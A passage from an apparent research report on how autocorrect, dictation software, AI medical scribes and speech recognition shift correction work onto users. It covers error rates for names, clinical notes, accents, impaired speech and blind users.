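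For an able-bodied phone user, the same glance takes much longer relative to the time needed to type a letter. Someone typing 33 words a minute needs about 0.36 seconds per letter. Alharbi and colleagues found that people paused 0.97 seconds before choosing a predicted word, long enough to type nearly three letters. Using predictions saved their participants 3.4 characters per phrase, but a chosen word took about two seconds longer than an average one. Part of that gap is probably due to word length, since people chose predictions mostly for longer words.

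| Study | Typists | Words a minute without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trnka and colleagues, basic list | 28 people, artificially slowed | 5.15 | 5.62 |
| Trnka and colleagues, advanced list | the same people | 5.15 | 8.17 |
| Palin and colleagues | phone users, different people in each group | 34.8 | 32.8 |

Results for disabled typists are more mixed than this contrast suggests. *Influence of the Number of Predicted Words on Text Input Speed* (Pouplin, Roche and colleagues, 2015) tested 45 people with spinal cord injuries in the neck. The 30 with lower injuries, who could use an ordinary keyboard, typed more slowly with prediction, whether the list showed three, six or eight words. The 15 with higher injuries, who used their head or chin to control an on-screen keyboard, typed at the same speed with or without it. Earlier studies had found effects ranging from a 71%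 loss of speed to a 45% gain.

Poor word lists explain some of the missing gain. Pouplin and colleagues listed the predicted words alphabetically and stopped the software from learning new ones, because most people with these injuries use commercial software without the advanced settings. In *Influence of word prediction settings* (2015), people with high-level injuries typed faster once the software adapted to the words they used. So part of the gain depends on whether a therapist or the user has set up the software.

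Palin and colleagues found that people who relied more on prediction pressed fewer keys per character but typed more slowly, while people with more autocorrected words pressed more keys but typed faster. Users have to attend to autocorrect mainly when it fails, but to a list of predictions at every word. Someone in pain may still reasonably prefer fewer movements to more words a minute. Trnka and colleagues' participants also found typing with the advanced list much less tiring than typing without one, though Pouplin and colleagues found no difference in fatigue.

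These figures come from keyboards of 2020 or earlier, and Alharbi and colleagues deliberately imitated a slightly dated keyboard. Stronger language models should raise s, but people still have to read the suggestions. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) aims to simulate how people divide their attention between keys, text and suggestions. Testing new designs on real people is expensive, especially with eye tracking, and participants need time to adapt to each design.

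### Names that the dictionary lacks

Many of the wrong replacements in Alharbi and colleagues' experiment were of names, including Diane, Lara, Doyle and Omaha. When a name is missing from the dictionary, the software treats it as a misspelling of the most similar word in the dictionary. The Star's *'I Am Not A Typo'* (2024) reports that keyboards changed the names of two campaigners, Rashmi and Dhruti, to "Sashimi" and "Dorito". "Sashimi" is two edits away from "Rashmi", close enough for a rule like the experiment's to make the replacement.

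Nobody can list every name in advance, but many of the names missing from spellcheckers were already in use. Language Log's *Cupertino Creep hits DC GOP* recalls that Microsoft added "Osama" to its spellchecker after the attacks of September 2001, when nobody could have predicted that it would also need "Obama". The British campaign I Am Not A Typo, which began in March 2024, ran names given to children in England and Wales through Microsoft Word's UK English dictionary, and Word flagged 5,492 of 13,532, or 41%. Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)* reports that Word flagged Esmae, which parents gave to 2,328 girls between 2017 and 2021, while it accepted Nigel, which 36 boys received. A 2025 rerun on the names of babies born in 2023 found 43%, according to MadTech. The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by 'harmful' autocorrect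 filters* (2024) reports that the campaign found 1,430 of 3,367 names flagged in Northern Ireland.

These percentages count each name once, however many children have it. Cambrian News reports that Word flagged seven of the 100 most common Welsh girls' names. The test measured red underlining on a computer, not how often phones change names in messages.

Microsoft agreed in December 2025 to update its UK dictionaries, according to Purpose Awards' *I Am Not A Typo*. Guided by official baby-name data, the company added hundreds of names and improved the software's matching of likely names that aren't on the list. When the campaign repeated its test, Word flagged 2% of the names. The official data had been public for years, so Microsoft could have done this work once, much earlier, instead of leaving people with names like Esmae to add them to their own dictionaries. Writing for Microsoft, Jayaraman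 (2024) concedes in *Microsoft's commitment to global inclusion in action* that flagging a name as a mistake can be "profoundly invalidating", and adds that no dictionary can hold every name.

### When the typist can't simply switch it off

Autocorrect is a fair trade-off for most people. The person who fixes a wrong replacement is usually the one whose other typos it corrected, each fix takes seconds, and anyone who finds it more trouble than it's worth can turn it off. People also limit their use of word prediction. In an earlier field study that Palin and colleagues cite, 27 of 30 people used it, but for only about 1.6% of the words they entered.

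Autocorrect takes more effort to turn off when an organisation supplies the software. The University of Portsmouth's *Managing autocorrect and spellcheck in Microsoft 365* tells staff and students that they can't manage correction centrally across the Microsoft 365 apps, so a word added in one app may still be marked as an error in another. Microsoft scheduled autocorrect for Teams, its workplace chat program, for January 2026, on by default for everyone. Users can turn it off but can't add their own corrections, a choice that Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Messaging Gets Autocorrect* (2025) calls flawed.

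Typists with disabilities may need autocorrect or word prediction but still lose a lot of time correcting its errors. Without a quick undo, deleting a wrong seven-letter word and retyping it requires 14 key presses. This takes about 5 seconds for a phone user typing 33 words a minute, but 32 seconds at the pace of the slowed typists in Trnka and colleagues' study.

People who receive messages can't prevent autocorrect errors in them by changing their own settings. The journalist Dhruti Shah writes in *I'm not a typo, so why does autocorrect keep changing my name?* (Hyphen, 2024) that people got her name wrong long before social media, but that the mistakes turned from annoying to harmful as communication moved online. When a colleague's phone changes her name and the colleague doesn't notice, she has to point out the error or put up with it.

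## What happened when dictation software replaced the typist?

Unlike autocorrect, which changes occasional words as someone types, dictation software produces all of the text. In hospitals it replaced typists, whose job had included getting the words right. Reports then reached other doctors sooner and hospitals paid less for typing, but the doctors who dictated had to find and fix the software's errors themselves.

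### Speaking is faster than typing until the corrections start

In a 1999 study by Karat and colleagues, dictation was slower than typing once the time spent on corrections was included, even though people talk much faster than they type. The study compared three commercial dictation products with the keyboard, using 24 people who were new to the software. According to the summary in *Speech Error Correction* (Larson and Mowatt, 2003), people copying a text managed 32.5 corrected words a minute at the keyboard and 13.6 by dictation. Larson and Mowatt also cite industry claims that dictation would let people enter up to 140 words a minute. Four researchers who used the products for real work, over ten sessions with each, reached 25.1 corrected words a minute, which was still slower than typing.

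Some of the lost time went on errors that the corrections created. To fix a misheard word, a user might say "select" and then the word, to highlight it. If the user pauses after "select", the software may type both words into the text instead. The user now has the original error and two unwanted words to fix, and the command to delete them can go wrong in the same way. In Karat and colleagues' study, 32% of corrections repaired problems that an earlier correction had caused. At that rate, every 100 original errors take about 147 corrections (100 ÷ 0.68).

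People most often tried to fix an error by saying the word again, which worked only 47% of the time. Efficient users switched to another method after two failures, but many people kept repeating the word. Beginners needed an average of 7.3 steps to fix an error and experienced users needed 3.5, though it could take as few as two.

Larson and Mowatt at Microsoft tested dictation with 12 people, using a poor microphone to produce plenty of errors. Participants took an average of 53 seconds to dictate a paragraph of about 90 words and 544 seconds to correct it. When they had to select and repeat each wrong word by voice, and could use an on-screen keyboard only after two failed attempts, corrections took 1,029 seconds. With the keyboard from the start, corrections took 314 seconds. A typist working at 32.5 words a minute would have copied the paragraph in under three minutes.

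Microsoft then changed the controls for its Tablet PC so that users held down one button to dictate and another to give a command. The software could no longer confuse the two, and errors stopped compounding. Microsoft thereby removed part of the correction work without waiting for perfect speech recognition.

### Radiologists as their own typists

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, used to dictate their reports for a transcriptionist to type, then read the typed copy and sign it. With speech recognition, the software types the report and the radiologist corrects it.

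*Voice Recognition Dictation* (Pezzullo, Tung and colleagues, 2007) compared dictation software with transcription by typists on 200 non-urgent spine scans at an outpatient imaging centre in Rhode Island. Radiologists took 50% longer to dictate reports with the software, even though the reports were 24% shorter. Before sign-off, 90% of the software's reports contained errors, compared with 10% of the transcribed ones. The radiologists' own checking reduced the software's rate to 35%, still three and a half times the rate for transcribed reports. In an informal survey, every radiologist was dissatisfied with the software.

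The researchers also priced the extra work, putting a radiologist's time at $175 an hour and a transcriptionist's at $16. The software added 104.5 minutes to each radiologist's day, or about 2.09 minutes per case at 50 cases a day:

2.09 minutes × $175 ÷ 60 = $6.10 per case

$6.10 × 12,500 cases a year = $76,250 a year

The $6.10 loss per report matches the cost of the radiologist's extra time alone, so it seems to leave out the wages that the hospital no longer pays the typist. Subtracting them would shrink the loss but probably not reverse it, because a typist earning $16 an hour would have to spend 23 minutes on each report to cost $6.10.

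A study by Koivikko and colleagues in the same journal issue had results that favoured speech recognition. They followed 14 radiologists at a Finnish university hospital for two years as it moved from cassettes to software, and covered more than 20,000 examinations. According to *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care*, from 2014, the average time from scan to available report fell by 81%, from 1,486 minutes to 280, and the share of reports ready within an hour rose from 26% to 58%.

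Both results can be true. The Finnish figure measures how long the report took to arrive, which includes the time a cassette waited for somebody to collect, carry, rewind and transcribe it. Software removes that wait even if the radiologist spends two minutes longer on each report.

Each study's design also favoured its conclusion. Pezzullo and colleagues did not let radiologists use report templates, which can fill in the standard parts of a spine report and save a lot of dictation. The Finnish hospital's cassettes were already outdated, and a telephone or digital dictation service would have shortened the wait without speech recognition. The settings also differed, because a trauma hospital needs reports urgently and an outpatient centre mostly doesn't. No experiment has separated these explanations, but only the Rhode Island study counted the cost of the doctor's time.

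Other comparisons show a similar pattern. In 2000 the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported on Duke University researchers who compared 125 dictated reports with 153 that transcriptionists typed on a day when the speech system crashed. The review also describes a 2001 emergency department study of two doctors and 47 charts.

| Setting | Speed with software, against a typist | Errors with software, against a typist | Money |
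|---|---|---|---|
| Duke University | approved after 26 hours, against 35.7 | in 94.4% of reports, against 13.7% | saves about $475,000 a year |
| Emergency department | chart ready in 3.55 minutes, against 39.6 | 2.5 per chart, against 1.2 | saves about $334,000 a year |
| Rhode Island imaging centre | dictation takes 50% longer | in 90% of reports before sign-off, against 10% | costs $76,250 a year |
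| Finnish university hospital | report ready in 280 minutes, against 1,486 | not reported | not reported |

Duke's annual saving is the entire bill for its transcriptionists, so the calculation leaves out the cost of the radiologists' time. The best evidence that the software can add little to doctors' work comes from the emergency department, where doctors spent 3.65 minutes dictating and editing a chart with the software and 3.77 minutes with the typing service, although the finished charts from the software had twice as many errors. In radiology, extra time seems to be common, but the amount varies widely. AuntMinnie's *SR systems impede report preparation and accuracy* describes a conference poster that analysed six studies, in which radiologists' dictation time rose by 15% to 190%.

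### Who kept the savings?

Houston Methodist, a hospital group in Texas, published unusually clear accounts of the change in 2016. After it introduced a new dictation system, the share of reports that radiologists edited themselves rose from 40% to 95.8%. According to the group's *Improved radiology dictation system*, the number of reports sent to transcriptionists fell from 40,000 a month to 2,944. At $1.85 a report, the monthly bill fell from $74,000 to $5,447, and the group projected savings of about $823,000 a year.

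The accounts leave out the time radiologists spent editing the other 37,000 reports. At $175 an hour, $1.85 buys 38 seconds of a radiologist's time. If editing a report added more than that, the group as a whole lost money on it. In Rhode Island, the extra time was more than three times as long. Houston Methodist's radiologists may have needed much less, because their system had customisable templates for each type of exam. The published figures don't show whether the group lost money, because only the typing was invoiced.

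Patients and other doctors did gain. Average turnaround in Houston fell from more than 300 minutes to less than 150. Emergency doctors no longer had to act on a quick reading and hope the radiologist would agree, because the official report arrived before the patient left the department.

A hospital radiologist told IT Pro, in *Speech recognition speeds clinical results*, that the share of reports ready on the same day rose from 45.5% to 83.8% within a month of the dictation software's arrival, and that three years later the department no longer needed its stenographers. An opinion article in Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, argued that radiologists bear the real cost in lost productivity and should receive part of any benefit. Based on anecdotes, it put the added work at 30 minutes to three hours a day.

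### Keeping the typist as an editor

Typists can still have a role when doctors use speech recognition. The software can write a draft, a transcriptionist can correct it against the recording, and the doctor can read and sign the result. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes through this process at two US health care organisations. They compared each note at every stage with their own transcript of the recording.

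| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 7.8% |

The researchers called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change the meaning of a note and so affect the patient's care. One draft replaced Rapamune, a drug that prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, with the heart drug verapamil. Another said that a patient "disagreed with this recommendation" when the patient had agreed with it. Transcriptionists reduced the number of such errors from 468 to 41, and the doctors' review reduced it to 21.

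At least one error remained in a signed note. The doctor had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it, so anyone reading the note would think the patient should take the drug every four hours.

Transcriptionists returned half of the notes within about an hour, while the doctors took a median of almost a day to sign them. An hour's delay matters in an emergency department but hardly at all for a discharge summary. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center used the same arrangement in radiology. AuntMinnie's *Transcriptionist proofreaders ease transition to speech recognition* quotes a speaker who said that it took "the burden of the larger corrections" off the radiologists. At the Rhode Island wages, a minute of a transcriptionist's correction time costs about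 an eleventh as much as a minute of a radiologist's.

### AI scribes draft the note from the conversation

An AI scribe, also called an ambient scribe, records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it, so the doctor no longer composes the text. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying evidence from older dictation systems directly to AI scribes. A scribe interprets the conversation, so it can leave out details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or add things nobody said. Checking also differs, because a radiologist who has just dictated a sentence knows what it should say, while a doctor reading a scribe's draft has to compare it with their memory of a whole conversation.

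The best evidence on time comes from a randomized trial of 238 outpatient doctors, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), which Paul Lukac and colleagues ran at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For two months, a third of the doctors could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third could use Nabla, and a third worked as before. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time in each note relative to the control group. For DAX users the reduction was 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. UCLA and the US National Institutes of Health funded the work.

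UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors given Nabla, an AI scribe, cut an average of 41 seconds from a note that had taken four and a half minutes. The control group, which had no scribe, cut 18 seconds, so the net gain was 23 seconds per note. That average covers all visits, but doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of them. If the whole gain came from the visits with a scribe, it was about 78 seconds for each of those notes.

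Doctors with either scribe also scored roughly 7% better on a measure of burnout, though the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. The doctors reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", mostly omissions and wrong pronouns, and the researchers recorded one mild patient safety event.

A larger 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues found similar savings. It compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes at five US academic health care institutions with 6,772 who did not. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day and 13 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. Adopters also saw one extra patient every two weeks, which brought in $167 a month per clinician, but their time in the record outside working hours did not change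 significantly.

Clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but only 32% of adopters used one that often. They were not assigned at random, and people who are well suited to the tool are more likely to use it often. Researchers at Mass General Brigham and the University of California, San Francisco, led the study with foundation, donor and federal money. Both health systems use such tools. Rotenstein sits on an advisory board for Augmedix, a company that sells medical documentation services.

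Time savings look much larger when researchers count only the writing. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that, in simulated primary care visits, documentation took 36.3% of the encounter without a scribe and 11.2% with one. The whole encounter, including reviewing and editing the draft, was not significantly shorter.

Some of the work moves to whoever reads the note later. *For the record*, a 2026 review, reports that several studies that found time savings also found longer notes. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* were positive about the effect on their workload but mostly negative about the length of the notes and the editing they needed. A few thought the longer notes captured things they would otherwise have left out.

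### How many scribe notes contain an error?

*One note in three*, published in August 2026 by Fox, Markham and colleagues, audits 565 notes from three unnamed commercial scribes. Its authors work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. Each product processed the same 142 consultations, none of which involved a real patient. Some were between real doctors and actors playing patients, and the rest were simulated or scripted.

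Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each checked those 5,898 against the transcript, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled disagreements. This process confirmed 618 findings, which appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). The products had no access to a patient record, which in a hospital might supply a name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a confirmed finding to 24.8%.

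Fox and colleagues then measured how much the result depended on the reviewer by comparing four ways of judging 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, strict, with a third model settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
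| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards the finding | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient instruction told the model to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, however minor. The notes and the possible errors were identical, but the share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. So a buyer who hears that a scribe makes errors in a third of its notes learns little without knowing what counted as an error. The standard also affects how much needs correcting, since strict review left 1.2 findings per note and lenient review left 8.9, some of them duplicates.

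Human reviewers seem closer to the lenient end. A doctor who co-wrote the paper and an independent clinician judged separate samples without knowing the models' verdicts. They accepted 32 of the 33 flagged errors that the models had confirmed, but also all 13 that the models had rejected. Either the strict standard throws out real errors, or clinicians tend to agree that a flagged error is real. These samples can't distinguish the two explanations.

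The reviewers' standard also changes which errors seem common. The strict reviewers confirmed 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and measurements, which they could check against the transcript, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, which required judging whether the missing fact belonged in the note. Omissions made up 23% of the audit's confirmed findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits with human reviewers. When Fox and colleagues instead counted notes with at least one omission, the share was 15.4%, close to the 18% in a study where doctors assessed their own AI-drafted notes.

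Error rates look lower when counted per sentence than per note. Fox and colleagues cite a study, with authors tied to a scribe company, in which 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes contained invented material. If such sentences were distributed randomly, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

### Do doctors' own notes contain fewer errors?

Fox and colleagues' audit has no human-written notes for comparison, so it can't show how many errors the scribes add. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) includes that comparison. Its reviewers found invented material in 31% of the AI's notes and 20% of the doctors' notes for the same visits. On those figures, the scribe increases the share of notes with invented material by 11 percentage points. All the authors disclosed a relationship with the company whose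 product they tested. The 20% figure for doctors may also include things they knew but did not say aloud.

Independent comparisons of AI scribes and human note-takers disagree. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Reddy and colleagues, in which 30 raters scored notes on five standard cases from 11 AI scribes and 18 people without knowing which were which. The AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a small hospital trial, found higher overall scores for the AI scribe, which averaged 37.06 out of 40 across 18 pairs of notes, against 34.6 for the clinicians. The scribe did best on thoroughness and organisation, but scored slightly lower than the clinicians on accuracy (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83).

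These are overall quality scores, and a reader may reasonably prefer a tidy, complete note to a terse one. But a well-organised note with the wrong dose can be more dangerous than a messy note with the right one. None of these studies tracked how the errors affected patients.

### What the signing clinician has to catch

Fox and colleagues suggest that doctors concentrate on five parts of the draft. The largest group of confirmed errors concerned medicines and allergies. One note gave half the paracetamol dose the doctor had stated, and another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A later doctor who believed the record might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

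Doctors also need to check for examinations that never took place. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, in one case after the doctor had said aloud that an examination wasn't possible. Doctors need to check the patient's identity too if the record doesn't supply it, since one scribe gave a patient whose name was inaudible the name "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. Scribes can also record plans as completed actions. One note listed a heart tracing as done that day when it still had to be booked.

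The last thing to check is whether the note includes the diagnosis. One scribe repeatedly left out the working diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient but kept the advice based on it.

A doctor will notice "Gemzar" just by reading the draft. The halved dose looks like a normal prescription, and a missing diagnosis leaves nothing on the page to correct. To catch either error, the doctor has to remember the conversation, perhaps several patients later. Fox and colleagues did not test how many of these errors doctors catch before signing, and people are often bad at this kind of checking.

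Careful checking also reduces the time saved. If the saving is 78 seconds a note, a doctor who spends an extra 75 seconds comparing the draft with memory gains almost no time, though perhaps still some relief from typing.

Health systems still rely on the clinician's signature. When Stanford's hospitals introduced DAX Copilot in the emergency department, the note template included a statement that the clinician had reviewed the text, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. Britain's regulator does not treat a scribe that summarises a consultation as a medical device, on the grounds that a clinician reviews the summary.

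A few services again pay people to correct the software's draft before it reaches the doctor. *For the record* describes one in which human scribes review the AI's draft. Doctors' after-hours documentation rose at first and then fell, and the units of work they billed for increased by 12.1%.

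## Why does the same tool leave some people with more correction work?

Two people using the same product can end up with very different amounts of correction work for three reasons. The software may make more errors for one of them, which raises p in the formula for counting minutes. One may find the output harder to check, which raises the checking time V or lowers d, the chance of catching an error. And one may lose more when an error gets through, which raises H. Some people face all three at once.

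### Some voices produce more errors

The best-known measurement, now dated, comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested the speech recognition services of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The clips averaged 17 seconds and just under 50 words, so a Black speaker would have had about 17 words to fix in each and a white speaker about 9. In 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers', more than half the words were wrong, which makes a transcript hardly worth correcting.

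The gap was equally large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that the problem was in the part of the software that matches sounds to words. Unusual vocabulary did not cause the gap, because the services knew 98% to 99% of the words either group used. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, who used fewer features of African American English than those at the other two sites, had error rates close to those of white Californians.

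*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2022 versions of four commercial speech recognition services on recordings of 16 people from the Pacific Northwest reading word lists. The mean word error rate was 15% for white speakers and 20% to 23% for African American, ChicanX and Yakama speakers. The choice of service mattered even more. Amazon's had error rates of 7% to 13%, depending on the group, while Apple's, Google's and IBM's had at least 14% even for white speakers. Sixteen speakers are too few to rank the companies, but a deployer that tests several services on its own customers' voices may be able to prevent much of the extra correction work.

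Newer speech recognition systems have not reliably closed the gap between accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, measuring the difference in word error rate between a standard accent and the worst-served accent in each set. The average gap across systems ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English against standard southern British, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English against mainstream US English. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Using the worst-served accent maximizes the measured gap, but speakers of that accent have to correct the output.

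Metzger and colleagues partly blame how developers test. The technical reports behind these systems contain 61 evaluations on English test sets, and only 12 considered a range of accents. Every report tested mainstream US English, so developers would notice if a new version got worse at it, but they often would not notice a decline for minority accents. The error rate for those accents sometimes rose by as much as 65 points from one generation of systems to the next.

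Some speech recognition errors also seem to persist in larger or better-trained models. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines two regular features of that dialect in 10,036 utterances. One is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and the other is shortening a final cluster of consonants, so that "test" becomes "tes'". The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while the shortened consonants mostly affected the word that contained them. When both occurred together, the combined effect was the sum of the two. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the penalty for either feature.

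Training a speech recognition model on the kind of speech it will transcribe can greatly reduce its errors. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for handling emergency calls in Caribbean accents, cites work in which OpenAI's largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois. A smaller Whisper model had a rate of 30% after the researchers trained it further on Patois recordings from a collection of about 43 hours. That is still too high for a transcript that nobody checks, but a person could plausibly correct the errors.

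### Impaired speech

The differences are larger for people with dysarthria, speech that illness or injury has made slurred, slow or weak. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on recordings of eight people. For mild dysarthria, the leading services had word error rates of 1% to 2%, as good as for typical speech. For moderate dysarthria, the best rate was about 18%, and for severe dysarthria, every service exceeded 51%. Two of the people with severe dysarthria had average error rates of 49% and 78%, so a severity rating is a poor guide to how well the services will work for one person.

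Some of the errors depended on the instructions given to the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes produced text in another language when the speech was severely impaired. Telling it to transcribe the English word for word cut its error rate from 60% to 53%. A user would have to know to ask for this, and similar instructions made some other models worse.

The University of Illinois runs the Speech Accessibility Project, which collects recordings so that developers can train on impaired speech. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) explain why it was needed in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*. Between 2008 and 2023, the best speech recognition error rates fell to a third of their earlier level for dysarthric speech and to a fifth for other speech, so the ratio between them grew by two-thirds. The largest suitable public collection in English held 22 hours of speech from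 16 people. The project's competition offered about 415 hours from 524 people, and the winning team reached a word error rate of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for an unmodified Whisper model.

In a second competition in 2026, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan reached 11.69% against a baseline of 21.53% (*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, 2026). They also sorted 124 people whose voices were new to the software by how badly an ordinary recogniser did on them. The table gives the share of wrong characters in sentences that were not in the training data.

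| How hard the speaker is for an ordinary recogniser | Speakers | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Severe | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| Very severe | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% |

The people who needed the most help gained the most, but they still had 16 times the errors of the mildest group. For new speakers, 2.6% of characters were wrong when the test reused sentences from the training data, compared with 6.4% on new sentences. A buyer should therefore ask whether a published figure comes from reused or new sentences.

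Word error rate also does not account for meaning, as the oven caption showed. Zheng and colleagues found that, for the spoken question "how do you spell exercise", the transcript "how to spell exercise" kept far more of the meaning than "how do you feel exercise", although it had more errors. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) also concludes that word error rate alone cannot show whether a system is useful to a person with a speech disorder.

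Training a model on one person's voice can cut the errors further. Nguyen and colleagues found only 0.75% of characters wrong when people repeated sentences they had already recorded for training. But the speaker has to make those recordings, and may find speaking tiring. Alsayegh and Masood say collecting such recordings is often impractical or burdensome, so they tested the services as sold.

### What speakers do about it

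People whose speech the software misrecognizes do extra work before there is any text to correct. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. When a voice system failed, 83% repeated themselves. At the three sites outside Atlanta, where the questionnaire offered more detailed options, 73% spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 60% changed their words. About a quarter of the whole sample imitated the voice assistant's way of speaking, and 22% asked another person to operate the device.

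About half (49.8%) said they stopped using the technology. Everyone in the sample used voice technology regularly, so some of them probably gave up on only one device or one attempt, and people who had given up on it for good would not have qualified for the survey. The participants were volunteers, many of them from community centres and universities, so the percentages don't describe whole communities.

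One participant from the Gulf Coast uses a "white voice" to get a quick response from Siri, and another compared the effort to talking to a foreigner. A Navajo speaker in Tucson knew that nobody had designed the technology with her community in mind but still asked herself what she was doing wrong. An earlier paper, *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), found that recognition failures leave African Americans feeling "othered", or treated as outsiders.

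People who change how they speak to be understood by the software, for example by putting on another accent, are doing correction work in advance. This lowers the error rate in everyday use and makes the software look better than it is. A developer that measures errors only from live recordings will miss this work and the people who stopped using the software. Even so, three-quarters of the participants were willing to give voice samples to improve the systems, and 63% would pay for a version that worked better for them.

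### Checking without sight

A sighted person can check a dictated message at a glance. A blind person usually has to listen to the phone read it back, and "their" and "there" sound the same. When Azenkot and Lee studied eight blind people in 2013, dictation was nearly five times as fast as an on-screen keyboard, but the participants spent about 80% of their time editing. Those participants did catch errors, but in a later study of 12 blind and 12 sighted people, described in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024), people without visual cues missed more than half of the speech recognition errors.

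Hong and Kacorri ran a similar test with a phone camera app that named 15 groceries. Twelve blind and low-vision people went through the groceries twice at home, judging whether each name was right. The app was wrong about a quarter of the time. Participants caught 49% of the errors on average, and they felt certain or very certain in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong name. They decided faster the second time, in 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8, but caught no more errors. Even so, eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

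Whether people caught an error depended on the objects. Diced tomatoes and chicken broth feel different in the hand, but a can of Coke feels the same as a can of Diet Coke. The 49% figure is rough because it comes from only 12 people and 15 products. The overconfidence matters more, because people don't spend time checking something they feel sure of. In nine of the 20 pairings of a person with an app that participants described in the interviews, the person never verified the results.

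*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024; a different Alharbi from the keyboard researcher) reports interviews from autumn 2023 with 26 blind people about apps that read text and describe images. All 26 used Microsoft's Seeing AI, and seven used Be My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that describes photos and answers questions about them. They had four main ways of checking the apps' output.

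Many users tested an app on things they already knew. One person pointed Be My AI at the shelves of a familiar bar, and the description included brands that the bar didn't sell. Such tests teach people when to be suspicious, but they work only where people already know the answer. Others used touch and hearing. One person can tell a can of beans from a can of corn by shaking it. Another could tell from the wrapping that what an app had called an ice pop was a pack of corn on the cob.

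Sighted people were a third resource, and participants drew on them carefully. One asks the driver who collects her what colour her shirt is, because asking is no trouble. Another has his father show him where to point the camera on a utility bill, so the photo includes the amount due but not the account number. People also compared apps with each other, which settles a question only if the apps agree. When two apps described the same room, one description included a clock and the other a hat. A teacher who wanted her office phone's extension called the number Be My AI had given her and reached the school counsellor.

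Checks like these fail when the wrong output makes sense. The app Seeing AI turned the date "10/01", which meant January 10, into an instruction to complete the paperwork by October 1, and nothing in the sentence showed that the date was wrong. But participants correct "dot corn" to "dot com" in a web address without thinking. Some omissions are impossible to notice, such as when the app reads the words beside a checkbox without mentioning the box.

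Chatbots may make checking harder because they write fluent descriptions where older apps gave a label. One participant worried that a human-sounding answer would make people more likely to believe it, and Hong and Kacorri expect errors to be harder to find in longer text. Users can question a chatbot's answer, but one chatbot kept describing a participant's white cane as a hiking pole after she asked whether it was a cane. These interviews took place when Be My AI was new, so they are a poor guide to how often image-describing chatbots make mistakes in 2026.

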